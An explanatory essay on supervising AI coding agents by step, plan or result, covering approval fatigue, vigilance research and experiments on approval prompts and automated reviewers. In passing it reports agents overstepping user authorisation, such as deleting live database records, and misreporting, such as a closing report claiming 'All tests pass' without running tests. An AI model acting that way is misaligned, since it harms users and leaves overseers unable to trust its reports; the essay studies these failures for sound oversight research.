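# When closer human supervision of AI agents makes results worse

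## What it means to supervise an AI agent by step, by plan or by result

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or using a browser. It can delete files, send messages or move money, and some of these actions can't be undone, so both the people who use agents and lawmakers want a way to control them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard for high-risk systems.

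A supervisor can approve each action as it comes up, approve the goal and the plan before work starts, or judge the result at the end. Whether approving each action is the closest supervision and therefore the safest, as it seems to be, depends partly on what "close" means. The word has several meanings, and following an agent through a piece of work shows that supervision can be close in one sense but not in another.

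### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs the call, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes the same loop in general terms, in which an agent infers a next step, acts, observes the result, and uses that observation to inform the following step.

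Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a typical sequence for fixing failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. A hard repair repeats this cycle many times, and Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. Nobody can list those calls in advance, because each depends on the results of earlier ones.

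A person can check an agent's actions within this loop, because the model only requests a tool call, and the surrounding software that carries it out can hold it until the person answers. Developers can therefore choose how much an agent does alone separately from how capable it is, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues. They might require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The paper describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its running example, the user asks for a study of the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent has the same model and tools whichever role the user takes. When the user is an operator, they plan the research and open the browser, and the agent suggests searches. When the user is a consultant, the agent drafts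 the research plan and asks them which literature to explore further.

### One repair, supervised at three levels

Suppose an online shop's payment program starts charging some customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the cause. The agent takes 200 actions. It reads or searches files 110 times, edits them 45 times and runs tests 44 times. The remaining action, number 143, deletes what look like duplicate records from a database. In its reasoning, the agent assumes the database is a test copy, but it is the live one.

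In step-level supervision, a person reviews, approves or directs individual actions while the agent works. Claude Code has a Manual mode for this, which according to Anthropic stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Each stop is an approval prompt, where the agent waits until a person allows or refuses one action. If reading and searching don't need approval, the developer faces about 90 prompts during the repair. At 20 seconds each, they take half an hour. The advantage is that action 143 is among them and she can refuse it. But it comes after dozens of harmless edits and test runs, and looks much like them on the screen. Zhu and Cai warn that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds. They add that calls can each be permissible but add up to something impermissible. For example, two edits in different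 files might together break the shop's refunds, even though each looks sensible in its own prompt.

Intent-level supervision happens mostly before the agent acts. The person sets or approves the goal, the limits and the plan, and leaves the method to the agent. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read and explore, but ordinarily it cannot edit the source code until the user approves a written plan. Here the plan might be to give every payment a number so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The developer may know that the bank's system already does this, so the fault must lie elsewhere. She would probably not have realised this if she had only been asked to approve the seventeenth edit. In April 2026, Anthropic described plan mode as shifting oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where the company finds that users most want to exercise judgment.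 The user can still interrupt while the agent works.

Software can enforce limits on an agent, whereas the agent may depart from a written plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about their work with coding agents, and one described keeping a "deny list" of things that the agent must never delete. If the developer in the example had withheld permission to change the live database, action 143 would have failed even with nobody watching. Approving the plan alone would probably not have caught the mistake, which was in the name of the database, because the plan may well have included a reasonable step such as "clear the duplicates from the test database". Zhu and Cai say that a person approving a high-level plan cannot catch errors of this kind, in the details of a single command.

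Outcome-level supervision means judging the finished work or its effects. Claude Code's accept-edits mode suits this approach. The agent edits the project's files freely, and afterwards the developer reads the diff, a listing of every changed line. She can also run the tests, make a trial payment and see whether the double charges stop over the following week. This review can be thorough, and one developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reads and approves every line. Still, tests cover only part of what a program should do, and Zhu and Cai add that tests written by the agent can share its mistaken assumptions. The more serious problem is that the review happens after the agent has acted. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version, but Anthropic says that no such copy exists for actions on databases and other remote systems.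 The developer can easily undo a bad edit she finds at the end, but she can't recover deleted payment records unless somebody kept a backup.

In practice, people can and do mix these levels. After approving a plan in Claude Code, a user can let the agent make its edits or approve them one at a time. xAI's coding agent presents its plan for review even when the user has set it to approve all actions automatically. An automated reviewer can replace the person at the step level. This is a separate model that checks an agent's actions and blocks some or refers them to a person. Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

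### What "closer" can mean

Two developers might supervise the same repair in different ways. One answers all 90 prompts, each showing a command to allow or refuse. The other answers none but reads the whole trace at the end, which records the agent's actions and stated reasons. It is hard to say which of them supervised more closely, because the first intervened far more often and the second had far more detailed evidence.

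How often a supervisor intervenes is a separate choice from how much detail she can see. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer as it works. The file records all 200 actions even if nobody interrupts any of them, and the developer can read the whole file or just the part about the database. A supervisor can also intervene often while seeing very little. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises the bare question "allow this action?" because the person answering cannot see what authority she is lending.

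In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly separate monitoring from intervention. Monitoring concerns whether the overseer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly, while intervention concerns what she can do to stop, override or modify the system. Planners who use their oversight template specify the frequency of each separately, so a hospital could monitor a diagnostic system continuously and intervene twice a year.

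The timing of a check also matters. For action 143, the useful time to check is just before the command runs. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person "in the loop" provides no meaningful control if she has the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. Zhu and Cai call it notification rather than control when an agent asks after doing something irreversible. But a check can also come too early, because nobody can test whether the repair works before it exists.

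Checks also differ in how much power they give the supervisor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme that varies this power with the risk of the action. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions and logs them, so the user can only watch. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, which amounts to a veto. The agent waits for explicit approval before taking risky or irreversible actions. A supervisor may also have the power to direct the agent by telling it what to do instead. This includes the override, in which she replaces the agent's choice with her own. Unlike watching, it carries the risk that her choice is worse than the agent's.

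These distinctions affect how to read the evidence. Suppose a company replaces its 90 prompts with a plan review that includes a full explanation, and results improve. The gain might come from fewer interruptions, better evidence, earlier review or some mixture, so the company could not conclude from this comparison alone that judging individual steps was the problem.

### Feedback in training is something else

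Researchers also use "step-level" to describe a way of training models, which is easy to confuse with supervising an agent while it works. In process supervision, a model receives feedback on each step of its work during training, while in outcome supervision it receives feedback only on the final result. This feedback changes the model and therefore its behaviour on later tasks, whereas supervising a working agent changes what happens in the current task. A developer who refuses action 143 saves the payment records, while a trainer who gives a similar action a low score makes future versions of the model less likely to propose it. No live database is at risk while the trainer decides.

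The phrase "human in the loop" has helped to blur this distinction. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several sources. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in debates over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. One user of a coding agent may now fill all three roles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a user's corrections to an agent's output can serve as a training signal. Even so, evidence that feedback on steps trains a better model does not show that approving steps makes a working agent safer.

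### What would count as worse

A way of supervising an agent can be worse because the agent completes fewer tasks, more harm gets through, people spend more time on it, or nobody is properly accountable when something goes wrong. It can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. For example, a developer who refuses all 90 prompts lets no harm through but doesn't get the repair. Allowing all 90 without reading them gets the repair done, but the developer loses the payment records and still spends the half hour.

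Writers on oversight prioritize different measures. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) emphasizes the efficiency people hope to gain by delegating, and warns that excessive oversight cancels out that gain. Zhu and Cai want evaluators to measure whether supervisors detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and how well the system recovers, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

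Answerability is the hardest to measure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. Governance includes records, named authority and a route for complaint, and an approval prompt supplies at most part of these. Clicking "allow" records who approved the action, which looks like accountability, but Gaube and colleagues describe how poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. However, Feng and colleagues observe that a lack of user involvement can also raise accountability concerns, and they recommend keeping the user in charge where mistakes have serious consequences.

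### The question and the case on each side

The question is whether a person gets worse performance and weaker accountability by supervising an agent's individual actions in real time than by spending the same attention on the goal, limits and plan, or on the result. The agent and the task must also be the same in each case. Attention has to be held equal because almost any check would look worthwhile if it took no attention.

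One problem with approving each step is the number of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, it becomes "impossible for humans to approve each action". People who try may develop approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more prompts. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further, arguing that routine approval provides no oversight at all. Another problem is that the developer may know too little to judge a single edit. The agent has just read 110 files and she has not, though she knows better than the agent what the shop needs. Armies have long applied similar reasoning in mission command, where a superior states the objective and its purpose and the subordinate chooses the method.

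Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should supervise AI agents while the agents are working. Agents make errors that a review of their output does not reliably catch, and some of their actions are damaging or irreversible. Testing beforehand cannot replace this supervision, because an agent built to find its own way through a task has no fixed list of action sequences to test. Approval at the outset is not enough either. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can intervene in a high-risk system and interrupt it, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that a consent screen shown only before the work begins does not meet that requirement. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, however, that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it.

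Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can identify action 143 in advance. The Singapore Consensus proposes human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, which would spare the developer most of her 90 prompts. This works only if the software detects that the database is live. *Authorization Architectures* treats how often to prompt as an open research problem, since people approve mechanically when there are too many prompts, and when there are too few, the prompts come after the irreversible step.

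## What happens to a person who approves every action

By the time the agent in the payment example asks to delete the records, the developer has answered about 60 prompts, all for harmless commands. She approved each one and the work continued. Refusing would have taken her more effort, because the agent would have had to find another route and she might have had to tell it which one. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and one complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

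She also gets little feedback. If she allows a harmful deletion, she may hear of it only when a customer complains the following week, and she is unlikely to trace it to one click among 90. In an ordinary session, she learns that allowing is quick and that nothing goes wrong afterwards. Since this is usually true, the habit is hard to break. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that time pressure, trust and the possible consequences of a request affect how closely people look at it. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

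Some users stop answering prompts altogether and let actions be approved automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and the paper explains that people accept this risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but allowing it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line.

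### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists began to study this kind of work during the Second World War, when British radar operators on long patrols were missing German submarines. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a laboratory version of the task. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how accuracy fell most in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early loss at about 10%. Psychologists call this decline in how often people detect rare signals during a watch the vigilance decrement.

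Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that telling users to read approval prompts carefully may not help.

Unlike Mackworth's pointer, though, an approval prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. The developer can't miss action 143 by glancing away, but she can misjudge it or allow it without reading it. Experiments on rare targets are therefore closer to her situation. In the best-known one, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target and varied how often it was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

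The effect also appears in hospitals, where lives depend on the search. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's regular work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancers were common, they missed 12%, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

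Dangerous commands may be much rarer than one in a hundred, and any particular kind, such as deleting records from a live database, may be rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

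A person can miss a target for reasons other than fatigue. Signal detection theory, which Klein and Feltmate use to review this research, distinguishes sensitivity (how well someone can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence she wants before she reports one). A radar operator with a strict criterion reports fewer submarines and raises fewer false alarms, though her sensitivity may be unchanged. According to the National Academies chapter, the vigilance decrement often reflects a stricter criterion, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate add that the observer may have stopped paying attention for a while. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, favour this explanation for rare targets, based on an experiment with 60 people.

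A strict criterion can be quite reasonable. Let L be how many times likelier a command is to look the way it does if it is dangerous than if it is safe. Someone who wants to keep her expected losses low should refuse the command when

L > (odds that a command is safe) × (cost of refusing a safe command ÷ cost of allowing a dangerous one).

Suppose one command in 90 is dangerous, and approving a dangerous command is as bad as refusing a safe one. The person approving commands should then refuse one only if its features are more than 89 times as common among dangerous commands as among safe ones. If half the commands were dangerous, the threshold would be 1. But losing the payment records might be a thousand times worse than a needless refusal. With one dangerous command in 90, that lowers the threshold to about 0.09, so she should refuse, or at least investigate, even commands that look fairly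 safe. The rarity of dangerous commands therefore justifies approving commands without checking them only for someone who has, or thinks she has, little to lose from a mistake.

Making people more careful has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

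### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment that existed only for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated reviewer that Claude Code uses in auto mode.

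The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

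The reviewer and the person both missed 110 commands. If every command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been stopped, so adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only six, or about 5%, of those it let through, where a backup would have been most useful. Six refusals is a small number, but the difference suggests that the commands most likely to get past the reviewer were also hard for people to recognise.

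Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The developer in the example, who has already handled 60 prompts, would be in the worse range. This is the best direct evidence for approval fatigue in people who supervise agents, but fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work. Some of the decline could also come from differences between people, because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. If the researchers placed the dangerous prompt at a random time, that would not entirely remove this difference.

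Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption, so an outside replication would be useful, although a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small choices in the analysis to explain. A bigger limitation is that the testers had no stake in the code. In the terms of the inequality above, allowing a dangerous command did them almost no harm, and testers who assumed that a command in a test environment could hurt nobody were right. Developers guarding their own live database would probably catch more than 13.6%, but it is hard to guess how many more. The mammography study suggests that rarity still reduces detection when the stakes are real, but its radiologists still found 70% of the cancers in the clinic.

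Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we cannot tell whether the testers had trouble recognising danger or were merely reluctant to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for its own experiment, in which 20 volunteers judged an agent's requests through conventional approval prompts. Half the requests were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and refused 8.3% of the benign ones.

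The volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, even though two-thirds of these requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps that the prompt did not show. The rarity of unsafe requests could explain much of the difference. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory (normally distributed evidence, with equal spread for safe and unsafe requests), people with the volunteers' sensitivity could stop only 13.6% of unsafe requests if they became more reluctant to refuse. They would then refuse about 0.9% of safe ones. The people and tasks also differed, so this calculation can't establish what happened in Anthropic's study, but it shows that people who stop only 13.6% of unsafe requests may still be fairly good at recognising danger.

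The reviewer's errors are better documented. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do sometimes stop such actions. The article calls switching to the reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

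People did much better in an experiment where overreach was more frequent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. By Yan's figures, participants who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, while automated review blocked about 54%. The 5.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. The conditions were also easier for people than those behind Anthropic's result, because the session was short and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal.

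Yan's remaining participants wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but fewer prompts did not bring better scrutiny, at least at these small numbers. These participants blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who had to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. Yan compared complete designs and can't say which feature was responsible for the difference.

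Anthropic's experiment counts against asking a person for frequent approval, but it doesn't prove that checking individual steps fails. The automated reviewer also checks individual steps, and it blocked most of the same commands that the testers judged. If anything, the result supports checking each step by means other than human approval. Anthropic did not test whether the same people would have caught the danger by reviewing a plan or the finished work.

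### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect supervisor approves 99% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users refuse only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they evidently read the plans and judge them.

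However, a developer who refuses a plan may be expressing a preference rather than catching an error. She might turn down a sound plan because she wants a smaller change or has just thought of something else she needs. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that such matters take up much of developers' attention. Asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% that its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. To find out whether people catch more errors in plans, someone would have to plant a flaw in a plan and count how many people noticed it, as Anthropic did with commands.

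Users' settings are stronger evidence that approval prompts wear people down, because many people have changed them to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow practically any code to run. A company whose policy requires approval of every action may therefore be supervising far fewer actions than it believes.

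Many developers who review agents' code carefully still approve some actions without close review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, which is not significantly lower. Knowing the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

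These are self-reports of habits, from a sample that the researchers did not intend to be representative. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the link between the two remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness of incidents probably does too little to overcome the routine, much as Mackworth's urging did nothing for his observers. It is unlikely to make anyone less careful. Supervision is also tiring. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

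Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The users had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

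Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomized test. People may well keep manual approval for their most dangerous work, and Anthropic advises them to personally review actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Manual approval would then look worse even if it prevented some harm. Counting only flagged sessions could also create a gap where none exists. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode and 60 in each contained serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,500 auto sessions, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, almost exactly the gap that Anthropic found, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. The comparison fits the experiment with the testers but adds only modest support.

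### Losing the skill to judge

A night's sleep might repair some of the harm from hours of answering prompts, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is also slower damage, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. A developer who leaves the coding to an agent spends less time looking for evidence and weighing explanations. After some months she knows her own code less well, so she is worse at judging the agent's proposed changes.

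Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential loop in which users' fatigue affects the agents, though they do not claim to have observed it. Companies treat approvals as a sign that a model did well, and may train later models on them. If tired users approve whatever plans sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such plans, which are harder to scrutinise.

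This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on skills comes from related activities or from users' own reports. For instance, it cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is far from showing that they would miss a dangerous command. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This explains why adaptation may be harder, but only repeated tests of the same people could settle whether developers lose the ability to supervise agents, and how quickly.

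If the argument is right, it applies to every level of supervision. The developer loses practice because the agent does the work, and the agent does just as much of it when she approves a plan and leaves it alone. She might even lose touch with the code faster that way, since she no longer sees the commands go by. But clicking "allow" 90 times is not practice at debugging, so asking people to approve every action will not preserve their skill.

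Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An organisation could respond to a missed error with a break or retraining. Planted errors would make errors more frequent and provide the feedback that approval prompts lack. The only remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues combined these two changes. That experiment suggests the developer would catch more dangerous commands but also refuse more safe ones.

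## What a step-by-step record shows a reviewer, and what it hides

Rest and practice might make the developer better at judging single commands. But some mistakes are not in any single command, so she could read every command with full attention and still miss them.

Suppose the agent in the payment example searches the logs and finds 40 double charges, each a pair of equal amounts charged less than ten minutes apart. It therefore writes code that ignores a charge if the same customer has paid the same amount in the last ten minutes. It runs the tests, which pass, and reports that the double charging has stopped. Each step is sensible and the report is true. But a customer who buys a gift card, and five minutes later buys another, now gets the second one free. The agent assumed that two equal charges always mean one purchase, and it never looked at the order numbers, which would have shown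 otherwise. Neither the assumption nor the missed check appears in the record as an action the developer could refuse. She would find the problem quickly if she tried to buy the same card twice, but the record gives her no reason to try.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied where such mistakes begin by having a model read the full traces of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the 88 runs from one public collection, the error typically began about a fifth of the way through. In 37 of those 88 runs, it began before the step that human annotators had blamed for the failure, usually because the plan or a list of supposed facts already contained a wrong assumption.

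In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 32 of the 68, the contradicting evidence was already in the trace when the agent went wrong, so a person approving each step could in principle have used it. In the other 36, it appeared only after that person would have approved the faulty step. These figures are rough, because Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check the model's annotations, but they suggest that a reviewer often needs to compare distant parts of a trace, which is hard to do one prompt at a time.

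### The agent's own account

A developer who doesn't want to read 200 actions can read the agent's closing report instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about 9% of the actions.

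The low figure is not alarming, since a short report has to leave most things out, but it does mean that reviewers get little warning of trouble from the report. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

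### When a sensible process leads to a wrong answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's record, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

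In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened to six participants. Three of them noticed but still did not reach the correct answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart that held only two. One participant believed the log, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

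The second study tested three shorter displays of a finished task. A flowchart showed the main actions in order, and a second display justified the answer in a few sentences linked to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent made. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. Each display came with its own questions, so part of the difference may be that some questions were easier.

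Six of the 12 participants explained accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer if agents follow sensible-looking plans whether or not they get the answer right. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and then misread one number. However, looking at the process did sometimes help. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, as the question required. The participant could spot this missing step only by comparing the process with the question.

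For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and readers could click it to see the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong.

The study reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. The difference of 41 seconds is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of about 62 seconds, which gives a *g* of −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

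Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48 (*g* = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers. But participants' confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85).

The ticks may explain some of this confidence. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. The ticks looked like the result of an inspection, but a reader who relied on them was relying on the agent's claims.

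With only 12 participants, these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for time, so the new interface may have saved a lot of time or none. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. Reliably detecting a true effect of 0.18 would probably take a couple of hundred people. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and this was one of several comparisons, so the result could be due to chance. Many participants also redid the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

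### Silent defects

A larger experiment found a similar gap between confidence and detection. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in each piece of code, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a visible failure, so the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not reveal.

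Participants readily recognised the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rarity of errors cannot explain this, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. Participants were also not worn out from answering dozens of approval prompts. The share who fixed a silent defect ranged from 9 in 12 to 1 in 12, depending on the defect. In the hardest case, a timetable program merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended.

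Participants did not seem to know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 for defects they fixed and 4.1 for those they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A team leader would probably learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than how confident they are.

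One task shows why effort was not enough. The agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but they ran a targeted check that could expose the defect in only 35. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 35 tasks, misread the result in five, and saw the problem but failed to repair it in four. In the 36 tasks without such a check, they fixed only two defects. The hardest part was therefore thinking of the right test. Knowing the subject seemed to help with this, since beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only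 six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it exposed the defect, and they interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

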